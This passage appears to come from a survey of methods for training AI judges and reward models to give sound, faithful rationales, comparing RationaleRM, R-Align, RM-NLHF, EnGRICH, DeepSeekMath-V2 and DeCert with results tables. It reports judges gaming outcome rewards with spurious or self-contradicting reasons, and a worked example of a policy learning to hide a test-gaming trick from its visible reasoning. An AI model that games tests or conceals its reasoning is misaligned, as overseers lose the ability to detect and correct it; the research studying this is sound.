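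Here $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, $P@k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match a human one, and $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if reason $k$ matches and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge matches two of them. If the matching reasons are the judge's first and third, the score is $(1+2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If they are its fourth and fifth, the score is $(1/4+2/5)/4$, or 0.16.

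A judge therefore scores higher by putting its best reasons first. But reasons after the last match aren't penalized, even if they are false, so adding a few more guesses at the end can raise a judge's score but not lower it.

The final reward multiplies the average precision by 1 for a correct verdict and by 0 for a wrong one. In the Tips advertisements example, o3-mini preferred the right response because of its emoji and headings. A judge with those reasons would receive a reward of 1 under outcome-only training and 0 under the combined reward. The multiplication turned out to be necessary because, when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge started giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. It could list the faults of one response and then choose that response without losing any reward.

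The main comparison was between judges trained with the combined reward and judges trained with the verdict reward alone, with the rest of the training unchanged. DeepSeek-R1, which had no role in the training reward, then matched the judges' reasons with human ones and labelled their flaws.

| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only training | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
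| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that only praise one response | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The reward for correct verdicts rose almost identically in both runs, so a developer watching only accuracy would have seen little difference. Under outcome-only training, the judge gradually stopped citing evidence and wrote more statements such as "the code has a logical error" without saying where the error was.

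The rise in one-sided praise is more informative than its disappearance. The outcome reward does not target praise, and the judge drifted towards it because checking the responses carefully did little to improve its verdicts. The combined reward discourages praise almost directly, because the human lists consist of faults and a compliment rarely matches one.

The creative-writing results suggest that much of what the judge learned was specific to HelpSteer3. Different people annotated the creative-writing comparisons, and on these the judge trained with the combined reward recovered only 1.4 points more of the human reasons than the untrained model, compared with 12 points more on HelpSteer3. The combined reward did prevent the seven-point fall that occurred under outcome-only training.

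The combined reward also produced more accurate judges than outcome-only training on two benchmarks that don't score reasons. On JudgeBench, which tests hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's score from 70.0% to 79.1% and the 30-billion-parameter judge's from 75.7% to 82.0%. On RM-Bench, which tests how well judges detect subtle errors and avoid style bias, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues don't list the untrained Qwen models' scores alongside these, so some of the difference could come from outcome-only training making the judges worse.

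They then used each of the two 30-billion-parameter judges to train the same starting policy and tested the results on Arena Hard v2, where an AI judge compares responses to difficult requests. On creative writing, the policy scored 41.1% before training, 62.0% after training with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% after training with the judge that had learned to match reference reasons. On the remaining hard prompts, the corresponding scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%. The confidence intervals of the last two scores overlap, so the second judge's advantage over the outcome-only judge is clear only on creative writing.

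### An all-or-nothing reward

In R-Align, a method from Lai and colleagues, a judge scores 1 if its verdict is correct and a meta-judge finds that the judge's rationale names the deciding factors in the reference rationale. Otherwise it scores 0.

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference rationales, but using it to check every rationale during training was too expensive, so GPT-OSS-120B did the checking. Its decisions agreed well with Gemini's, with F1 scores of 84 to 91 on the three benchmarks. But when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, 38% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 were spurious. Checking a reason against a reference is evidently much easier than finding a good reason without one.

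Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges, once each with this reward and once each with an outcome-only reward. They then used each trained judge, and each of the two untrained models, to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy earned 1 if the judge preferred its response to another model's and lost 1 if not. It also lost 1 if its response was much longer than the other model's. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and general conversation.

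| Judge that trained the policy | Judge's accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious share of its correct verdicts | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

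At both sizes, the policy trained with the R-Align judge scored best, a little over two points above the one trained with the outcome-only judge. Much of the gain came on WildBench and Arena Hard, two tests of general conversation. The R-Align policies also lost less of their mathematical ability. With the smaller judges, the policy's score on the AIME 2025 competition fell from 67.6 to 64.2 using R-Align and to 58.3 using the outcome-only judge. But its instruction-following score fell from 32.0 to 26.9 using R-Align and only to 30.3 using the outcome-only judge.

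Outcome-only training had mixed effects on the judges' reasons. On HelpSteer3, it raised the larger judge's spurious share by seven points but lowered the smaller judge's by one.

### Whether spurious reasons caused the collapse

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed in size and training as well as in their reasons, so the collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B can't establish that spurious reasons were the cause. The judges in the table are better evidence because each group of three started from the same model, but they only partly support that explanation. The larger outcome-only judge had a higher spurious share than the untrained Qwen3-14B, yet the policy trained with it did slightly better, at 59.4 against 59.1. That policy also didn't collapse, although 46.9% of the judge's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 59.0% for RRM-32B. If spurious reasons do cause collapse, the effect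 isn't simply proportional to their share.

The R-Align judges had lower spurious shares and produced better policies, but they also learned from a stronger model. They were rewarded for matching Gemini-3-Pro's rationales, which explain what makes a response good. The policies might have improved because of that knowledge rather than because the judges gave fewer spurious verdicts. Using reference rationales from a model no stronger than the judge could separate these two explanations.

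Lai and colleagues also report the correlation between each benchmark measure and the average score of the resulting policy. It was between 0.92 and 0.96 for the fidelity score, which requires a correct verdict and a matching rationale, but only between 0.22 and 0.38 for accuracy. The calculation covers the six judges in the table and RRM-32B, which has a large effect on the result. Without RRM-32B, the published scores give correlations on HelpSteer3 of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations for accuracy rise to about 0.65. Fidelity still predicts the policy's score better, but accuracy is also a useful predictor, and six judges built from two models are a small sample.

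### Extending human reasons to unlabelled comparisons

Few datasets include written human reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a different group at Alibaba, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), tried to get more use out of a small number of these reasons. Their method, RM-NLHF, also grades only the critique a judge writes of the two responses, not the reasoning that precedes it.

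They first compared ways of grading a critique, using 49 examples they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged directly whether a critique was sound, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of the human experts. GPT-5-mini improved from 49% to 86%, so they used GPT-5-mini with the human critiques during training. They measured similarity by F1, which falls when a judge adds points the experts didn't make. Counting only how many of the experts' points the judge recovered tended to cause reward hacking.

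RM-NLHF gives a correct verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus of $\lambda$ if the similarity is above 0.5, and gives a wrong verdict 0. This is more lenient than RationaleRM or R-Align, because a verdict that is correct by luck still gets most of the reward.

For comparisons without human critiques, a second model, called MetaRM, predicts the reward. It learns from the comparisons that do have them. Its input is the request, the two responses and the judge's critique, and its target is the reward that the human critique would give. On an unlabelled comparison, the judge's reward for a correct verdict is

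$$1+\max(0,\ \hat{R}_{\text{meta}}-1)$$

where $\hat{R}_{\text{meta}}$ is the prediction. If MetaRM predicts 1.3, the judge earns 1.3. If it predicts 0.8, the judge earns 1, because the verdict was correct anyway.

MetaRM has to keep learning while the judge trains, because a fixed version started out accurate but got worse as the judge's writing changed. The researchers therefore updated MetaRM at every step on new critiques of the labelled comparisons before using it on the unlabelled ones. Giving the bonus on labelled comparisons and only the outcome reward on the others worked worse than using no bonus.

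MetaRM isn't given an expert's reasons for an unlabelled comparison, so it has to judge the critique by what good critiques usually look like. It could learn to check for real faults or to recognise the specific, critical language that experts use. The trained judge used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often, than a judge trained on outcomes. This difference in wording doesn't prove that its criticisms were true.

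The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. The published average of 64.8% leaves out one of the seven. Giving the bonus for wrong verdicts too lowered the average to 62.8%, which fits the RationaleRM result, where rewarding reasons alone failed.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each of the two judges and had four AI models compare the two policies' responses on Arena Hard. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of the comparisons on average and lost 39%. Its lead ranged from 23 points when Gemini 3 Pro compared the responses to less than 6 with Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. Its responses were shorter than the other policy's, so a preference for longer responses can't explain the lead.

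### A rerun by a competing group

These gains were much smaller when another group tried the same rewards. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges from two other base models on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques. They then used the Gemma judges to train a policy that initially scored 15.2 on Arena Hard.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B judge, average of seven benchmarks | Gemma3-12B judge, same benchmarks | Policy's Arena Hard score |
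|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 65.9 | 67.4 | 19.2 |
| RationaleRM | 65.9 | 66.6 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 21.4 |

The RationaleRM reward needs human reasons for every comparison, so judges trained with it used only the 12,000 comparisons that had them. They matched the outcome-only judge with a fifth of the data, which could count in the method's favour. RM-NLHF could use all 60,000 comparisons, so its small or absent gain is more troubling. However, Li and colleagues were presenting a rival method and had less reason to tune the older ones carefully.

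EnGRICH uses the human critiques to train a model that lists the points a good rationale should cover for a given pair of responses. A second model reads the responses and marks each point as covered correctly, missing or misstated in the judge's rationale. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of points in these three groups, the score is

$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

EnGRICH gives a rationale 0.75 if it covers three of five listed points and omits the other two, but 0.67 if it gets one of those two wrong instead of omitting it. RationaleRM's reward, by contrast, treats an unmatched reason the same whether it is false or merely absent from the experts' list. However, EnGRICH still can't penalise a false claim unrelated to any of the listed points.

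As in RM-NLHF, the score is a bonus for correct verdicts. When all the judge's attempts at a comparison are wrong, EnGRICH also shows it the points it missed, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. The judge doesn't need the two helper models after training. The average benchmark score fell most when Li and colleagues stopped the first helper from learning during the judge's training, which again suggests that a fixed standard for good reasons doesn't stay useful for long.

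### Checking whether an alleged fault exists

A mathematical proof leaves less room for disagreement, so a checker can test whether a fault is real instead of whether an expert mentioned it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of proofs this way in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The judge summarises the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

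At first, the judge's reward depended only on how close its score was to the experts' score. The reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ is the judge's. A judge could therefore receive the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaw it described wasn't in the proof.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the judge's analysis. It checks whether each alleged flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the score. Mathematicians had graded a set of analyses by the same two criteria, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge's new reward was the product of three numbers: one for following the required format, one for the accuracy of the score, and the meta-verifier's grade.

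Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it doesn't justify one step. A judge gives it 0.5, but the judge's analysis incorrectly lists the case $n=1$ as missing. Under the old reward, the judge would receive 1. Under the new one, it receives 0 if the meta-verifier detects the error and grades the analysis 0.

The average grade of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier that gave those grades had also supplied the reward, so some of the rise could reflect analyses that suit the meta-verifier without being more accurate. Grades from the mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

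The meta-verifier checks the complaints that a judge makes, but a judge can also miss a fault. To label new proofs, Shao and colleagues therefore sampled many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check those that reported problems. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof got a 1. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they report good agreement with experts without giving a figure. The procedure can still fail if all the analyses overlook the same error.

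They also rewarded the policy for assessing its own proofs honestly. The policy writes a proof and then an analysis of it, and its reward is

$$0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the proof's score and $R_Z$ depends on whether the policy predicted that score and gave a valid analysis. If a proof has a fatal flaw, a policy that calls it perfect earns 0, while one that correctly explains the flaw earns 0.24. Without this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when a separate judge could easily find errors in them.

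With extensive searching and revision, the final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders. These results show that such a judge can help train a system that is very strong at mathematics, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

### Rewarding the policy's reasoning

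The policy's self-analysis is part of the answer it submits. Many policies also reason privately before they answer, and an outcome reward leaves that reasoning unsupervised too. Yu and colleagues found that outcome-only training often reduced the influence of a small Qwen model's reasoning on its answer and made the reasoning harder for an outsider to follow.

They call the first property causal importance. With $p_k$ as the probability of the model's eventual answer when its reasoning stops after token $k$, and $p_T$ as the probability after all $T$ tokens, the score is

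$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T)$$

where JS is a measure of the distance between two probabilities. Because the score is an average over all positions, a model that makes its decisive step early and then checks its work will score lower than one that reaches the same step at the end.

They call the second property sufficiency. In one task that involved changing a matrix, the Qwen model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices, which scored low on both measures.

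Yu and colleagues reduced both problems on eight tasks with scores near zero by first training the model to imitate worked explanations from o3-mini, without the answers, and then applying the outcome reward. With 64 explanations per experiment, causal importance ended at around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at around 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also improved when they used enough explanations.

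They also tried adding one of the two scores to the outcome reward. This improved both properties and kept accuracy about the same, without giving the policy any explanations to imitate. A policy could raise its sufficiency score just by copying the question into its reasoning, so they repeated the measurement after removing paraphrases of the question and found that the score still improved.

These rewards encourage a policy to write reasoning that it uses and that others can follow. A reward that penalises particular thoughts is riskier, because it can teach the policy to conceal them. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 40% of the time, while a program that only recognises the test inputs always passes. Passing earns 1 point, and mentioning the trick in the reasoning loses 1. Honest attempts then score 0.4 on average, using the trick openly scores 0, and using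 it without mentioning it scores 1. Training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common, so the policy can learn to hide the trick without any intention to deceive.

Developers would then lose a way to notice the trick. One precaution is to keep private reasoning away from whatever computes the reward, and OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not receive it. Training could still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer that the graders score.

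Training a judge's rationale carries less of this risk when the rationale is written for others to read and the judge's private reasoning stays ungraded. Developers can then still compare the rationale with the private reasoning. But the rationale becomes weaker evidence of how the judge decided. A judge that always prefers the longer response could learn to add the reasons an expert would have given. Whenever the longer response was the right choice, the judge would earn full marks for a rationale that had no influence on its verdict. If the judge writes its rationale before its verdict, Yu and colleagues' method could help detect this by cutting the rationale short and checking whether the verdict changes.

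## Scoring a judge's reasons without a reference

A reward that compares a judge's reasons with a reference requires someone to write that reference, and it can penalize a valid reason that the reference leaves out. Sun and colleagues designed DeCert (Decision-Certificate Supervision) to avoid both problems. It scores a rationale on soundness (whether its claims and inferences hold), coverage (whether it addresses the differences that matter) and decision support (whether its verified claims are enough to justify the verdict).

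### Soundness

The judge writes its rationale in a fixed form. For each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, it makes a checkable observation about each response, names a winner or a tie, and explains why. DeCert then turns the rationale into a graph that links each claim to the claims it depends on. DeCert's extractor may use only what the rationale states, whereas VeriCoT supplies missing premises.

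Each claim $j$ gets a grounding score $g_j$ and an inference score $\ell_j$, both from 0 to 1, and their product $\nu_j=g_j\ell_j$ is the claim's own validity. An observation rests on no other claim, so its $\ell_j$ is 1. A pure inference adds no new fact, so its $g_j$ is 1. DeCert then limits each claim to the validity of its weakest support:

$$q_j=\min_{h\in \mathrm{Anc}^+(j)}\nu_h$$

Here $\mathrm{Anc}^+(j)$ contains claim $j$ and every claim it depends on, directly or indirectly. Suppose a judge observes that response A never defines its symbols, and infers that A is less clear than B. If the observation scores 0.5 because A defines some of them, the inference also scores 0.5, however well it follows from the observation.

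The soundness of criterion $k$, written $s_k$, is the lowest $q_j$ among the claims about it, or 1 if there are none. The overall score is

$$S_{\text{snd}}=\prod_k s_k^{\omega_k}$$

where $\omega_k$ is the criterion's weight and the weights add up to 1. For code and science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If the weakest claim about clarity scores 0.5 and everything else scores 1, soundness is 0.90. The same weakness in a claim about correctness would lower it to 0.76.

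### Coverage

An empty rationale would have perfect soundness, so DeCert also needs a list of what the judge should have discussed. GPT-4o-mini reads the request, the two responses and the criteria, and lists up to six issues that should affect the choice. It gives each issue $t$ an importance $\rho_t$ from 1 to 3 and states which response the issue favours. Another model call matches the issues with the judge's claims, using each claim at most once:

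$$S_{\text{cov}}=\frac{\max_P\sum_{t,j}\rho_t\,P_{tj}\,m_{tj}\,q_j}{\sum_t\rho_t}$$

$P_{tj}$ is 1 if issue $t$ is paired with claim $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the maximum picks the best set of pairs. The match $m_{tj}$ is 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. Multiplying by $q_j$ means a false claim earns no credit for being on the right subject. If the list contains a calculation error of importance 3 and a missing step of importance 2, a judge that soundly explains the error but doesn't mention the missing step scores 3/(3+2) = 0.6.

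GPT-4o-mini makes the list without seeing the rationale or the verdict. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that reads an argument can adopt its assumptions, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls "frame inheritance". Frame inheritance accounted for at least 89% of the wrong solutions that judges accepted on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. The judges went through the solver's worked examples but never checked the rule against the grid it was supposed to predict.

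### Decision support

A rationale can be sound and still not justify its verdict. For each criterion, let $d_k$ be 1 if A is better, 0 for a tie and −1 if B is better. If the rationale's verified claims settle the criterion, $d_k$ has one value. If the rationale doesn't mention the criterion, $d_k$ could be anything from −1 to 1. With $L_k$ and $U_k$ as the lowest and highest values that the verified claims allow, DeCert calculates the total that is least favourable to the verdict:

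$$W=\sum_k\omega_k\,\min(vL_k,\;vU_k),\qquad S_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1+W}{2}$$

Here $W$ is that total, and $v$ is 1 if the verdict favours A and −1 if it favours B. The minimum counts each criterion at the value that helps the verdict least, which is $L_k$ for A and $-U_k$ for B.

Suppose a judge prefers response A to response B on a science question. Its verified claims show that A is better on correctness, the two tie on following instructions, and B is better on clarity. The judge doesn't mention completeness.

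| Criterion | Weight | What the rationale establishes | Worst case for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.40 | A wins | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | 0.25 | Tie | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.20 | Nothing | −0.20 |
| Clarity | 0.15 | B wins | −0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.05 |

The total is positive, so A wins even if B is more complete, and the decision support score is $(1+0.05)/2=0.525$. If the judge had also said nothing about instructions, that criterion could favour B too, making the worst case −0.20 and the score 0.40. The judge's remaining claims would still favour A, but they would no longer guarantee the verdict.

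The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$Q=(S_{\text{snd}}\,S_{\text{cov}}\,S_{\text{dec}})^{1/3}$$

With soundness of 0.9 and coverage of 0.6, the first rationale scores about 0.66 and the one that omits instructions scores 0.60. A zero on any of the three scores makes the overall score zero, whereas in an ordinary average two good scores would compensate for it.

Conceding clarity to B lowers the judge's decision support score by 0.15 in the worst case, as much as not mentioning clarity. Claiming that A wins on clarity would raise the score from 0.525 to 0.675, even if the claim is false. The soundness check should catch a false claim, but clarity is partly a value judgement, so this is harder than catching a wrong sum.

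### Testing the scores with deliberate faults

Sun and colleagues edited 2,000 judgements by inventing evidence while keeping the conclusions, removing the parts that supported the verdict, or reversing the verdict without changing the reasons. They then recorded how often each score fell by more than 0.05.

| Fault | Soundness fell | Coverage fell | Decision support fell | Overall score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
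| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

The three scores detect different faults, and omissions are the hardest to detect. Inserted faults may be easier to detect than a judge's own mistakes, so these rates don't show how many of those mistakes DeCert finds.

Two other edits should not have changed the score, but adding a true advantage of the rejected response lowered the overall score in 16.5% of cases, and adding true but irrelevant details lowered it in 20.5%. Some of these drops probably come from the rule that a criterion is only as sound as its weakest claim, because each extra claim is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. Training a judge on these scores therefore somewhat rewards it for being brief and one-sided.

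### Turning scores into training pairs

For each of about 12,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, Sun and colleagues collected three judgements from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They ranked the eight by

$$Q_{\text{total}}=\frac{O+\lambda Q}{1+\lambda}$$

where $O$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A correct verdict with the worst possible rationale scores 0.67, and a wrong verdict with a perfect rationale scores 0.33, so good reasons can never lift a wrong verdict above a correct one.

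If the eight judgements include both correct and wrong verdicts, DeCert makes a training pair from the best and worst. If all eight verdicts are correct, outcomes alone give no way to choose between the judgements. DeCert then pairs the judgement that has the best rationale with the one that has the worst, if the rationales' scores differ by more than 0.25. It discards comparisons on which every verdict is wrong.

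The question about light's travel time produced one of these pairs. Both judgements preferred the right answer and scored 1 on decision support. One identified the faulty conversion in the rejected response and scored 0.98 overall. The other accepted the five-minute answer as correct and scored 0.49 overall, with 0.23 on soundness.

The judges in training were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They first learned to imitate about 10,000 of the best judgements. They then trained on about 8,000 pairs of judgements using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better text in each pair and less likely to write the worse one. In about 3,000 of the pairs, both verdicts were correct. The checkers did all their scoring before training began, so the judges could not learn by trial and error what the checkers would let through, but they also got no feedback on what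 they wrote during training.

### Accuracy and response order

The HelpSteer3 test set has about 2,000 comparisons. Each judge saw the two responses in both orders.

| Judge | Correct in the original order | Same verdict in both orders | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 63.9% | 61.2% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation only | 70.1% | 67.6% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full DeCert | 73.0% | 74.2% | 60.0% |
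| Qwen3-8B, before training | 65.2% | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 68.5% | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, full DeCert | 71.5% | 81.4% | 62.9% |

Both judges became much less sensitive to order, although the training didn't target this. For Qwen, almost all of that improvement came from the pairs. But some of Qwen's new consistency comes from repeating the same mistake in both orders. The share of comparisons that a judge got wrong both times (the second-to-last column minus the last) rose from 14.3% to 18.5% for Qwen and fell from 16.0% to 14.2% for Llama.

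Any training on HelpSteer3 might improve results on its test set, so a comparison with outcome-only training on the same source data is more informative. In that comparison, DeCert raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen. JudgeBench counted a verdict only if it was correct in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. There, DeCert raised the score from 39.1% to 42.6% for Llama and from 48.3% to 52.0% for Qwen.

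To isolate the effect of the pairs with two correct verdicts, Sun and colleagues added them to outcome-only training. The share of RM-Bench comparisons that the judge got right in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9%. The extra pairs also increased the amount of training data, which might have helped regardless of what the pairs contained.

More data alone is evidently not enough to produce the gain. When the researchers built the training data with an ordinary average of the three scores instead of the geometric mean, the RM-Bench figure was only 43.0%, lower than with no such pairs at all. Yet the two averages detect faults almost equally well (86.5% against 89.5% for invented evidence). A ten-point difference on RM-Bench from such a small change suggests that the gain depends on fine details of how the pairs are chosen, or that results vary a lot between training runs.

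### Flaws in the reasons

Sun and colleagues also counted seven kinds of flaw that Wang and colleagues had defined for RationaleRM:

- comments only on style
- claims of correctness without evidence
- claims of relevance without evidence
- praise for one response without a comparison
- statements that nobody could check
- conclusions that don't follow
- contradictions

All seven flaws became less common. Conclusions that don't follow fell from 21.5% of reasons to 3.3%, and one-sided praise fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, so any incentive towards one-sidedness did not show up as more praise of this kind. Unsupported claims of correctness fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on human reasons brought that flaw close to zero, though the judges were larger.

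DeCert's judges also recovered more of the human reasons in the HelpSteer3 benchmark after training, even though the training used no human reasons. Their average precision was 0.21 before training, 0.22 after training without the pairs of correct verdicts, and 0.26 after training with them. This is better evidence than a rise in DeCert's own scores would be, because the measure comes from another group and relies on human reasons.

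### Editing the evidence

A judge might have learned to write convincing criticism without reading the responses closely. To test this, Sun and colleagues slightly edited one response in each of 1,000 comparisons to change an important issue. In the light example, the edit might correct the faulty conversion. A judge that reads the response should then stop criticising the conversion.

Llama's rationales adapted to the edit in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and the share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. Qwen's rationales adapted in 93.4% of cases, up from 87.2%, and the share that repeated a false claim fell from 30.5% to 7.3%. Qwen's earlier figures of 87.2% and 30.5% add up to more than 100%, so some rationales must have both adapted to the edit and repeated a false claim.

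These results show that the judges' written reasons depend on the content of the responses, but not that the verdicts depend on those reasons. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of faithfulness in reasoning models, therefore also requires the reasoning to influence the answer. It tests this by inserting altered reasoning and checking whether the output changes.

Another way to test for such influence is to remove the stated reasons and see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this with language models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. The researchers edited the medical record so that a model's grounds for rejecting a patient no longer applied. The best of the ordinary language models changed its decision in only 65.0% of cases. When a model didn't change its decision, it may have relied on reasons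 it didn't state. Some of the edited records may also have been faulty, since another language model checked them.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes the opposite test: change something that isn't evidence and see whether the verdict and rationale stay the same. The order of the responses isn't evidence, yet DeCert's Qwen judge changed its verdict on 18.6% of comparisons when the order changed. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the researchers ran Qwen with randomness in its output. In the others, order influenced the verdict, and a rationale about correctness and clarity would not reveal that influence.

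### How far to trust the checkers

DeCert's checks are also judgements by language models. The model that checks grounding must work out whether a calculation or factual claim is correct without running code or consulting documents. It can reliably confirm that a response contains the words "about 5 minutes", but it may make the same mistake as the judge on a disputed fact or a long program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that it is easy to invent an account of what a program does that seems plausible to a reviewer who doesn't run it.

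The list of issues is a weaker point. On 500 comparisons with issues annotated by people, GPT-4o-mini found 29% of the human issues, and 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. The larger GPT-4o found only 30%, although 42% of its issues matched. People's reasons also differ from one another, so an unmatched issue isn't necessarily wrong. But a judge that raised every point the annotators cared about could still get a low coverage score. In practice, the list is a kind of reference that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Its one advantage over the references that Gemini-3-Pro wrote for R-Align is that GPT-4o-mini wasn't told which response people had preferred, so it couldn't tailor the list to fit.

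Compiling the list seems to be harder than checking a rationale against it. When Li and colleagues trained EnGRICH with 0 to 12,000 human critiques, the model that lists the points improved as the number grew, while the model that checks whether a rationale covers them was accurate from the start and gained little. Human effort might therefore improve DeCert most if it went into the lists of issues.

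Sun and colleagues tested DeCert on two judges with 8 billion parameters and left open whether larger ones would benefit. A stronger judge might make subtler mistakes that GPT-4o-mini would miss. Sun and colleagues also tested the judges only on benchmarks and did not use them to train a policy, which is what a reward model is for.

### Related methods

DeCert is new, and no other group seems to have tested it yet. The closest independent evidence comes from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a judge called STEP-GRM. The judge writes its own criteria, picks a winner or a tie on each one, and then gives its verdict. During training, a separate 4-billion-parameter model, the probe, is given the request, the two responses and a single criterion, and makes its own choice. The judge is rewarded for agreeing with the probe as well as for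 a correct verdict. Because the probe isn't given the verdict, a judge that awards every criterion to its preferred response will lose part of the reward.

On HelpSteer3, the judge's rulings on individual criteria agreed with evaluations derived from human feedback 65.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% without the probe. Outcome-only training lowered agreement from 58.6% to 54.3%. This supports DeCert's basic idea that checking parts of a judgement separately can improve the reasons. However, STEP-GRM still depends on references. A much larger Qwen model wrote the criteria that guided its training and made the rulings used to train the probe.

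*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of what to look for by having the judge list the differences between the responses before it chooses any criteria. The judge must label each difference as material or immaterial. In its training examples, the model that wrote the criteria was given only the request and the list of differences, so it could not invent criteria to suit a response it already preferred. The later reward still compares the judge's points with a reference list from a larger model, and is given only when the verdict is correct.

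*ReflectRM* (2026) asks the judge directly which of two critiques is more insightful, accurate and fair. This is simpler because it needs no reference, graph or list of issues, but it relies on a single overall opinion. In the tests for RM-NLHF, models were much less accurate at judging critiques directly than at comparing a critique with human reasons. DeCert's narrower questions may be easier to answer, but only a test on the same critiques could show this.

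### Why scores from different papers can't be compared

These methods can't be reliably ranked by their published scores. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, DeCert reports 76.2% on RM-Bench, RightDiff 76.1% and STEP-GRM 75.7%, but published scores for the same judge can differ by far more than these do. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM-R²*, trained a judge mostly on rationales that another model had written to justify a given preference. The tables for RationaleRM and DeCert both include GRAM-R², GPT-4o and another trained judge, RewardAnything-8B.

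| Judge | Benchmark | Score in RationaleRM's table | Score in DeCert's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM-R² | JudgeBench | 81.0% | 43.7% |
| GRAM-R² | RM-Bench | 85.7% | 69.8% |
| RewardAnything-8B | JudgeBench | 62.6% | 51.1% |
| RewardAnything-8B | RM-Bench | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | JudgeBench | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | RM-Bench | 72.5% | 72.5% |

In RationaleRM's table, GRAM-R² beats GPT-4o on JudgeBench by 21 points. In DeCert's, it loses by 16.

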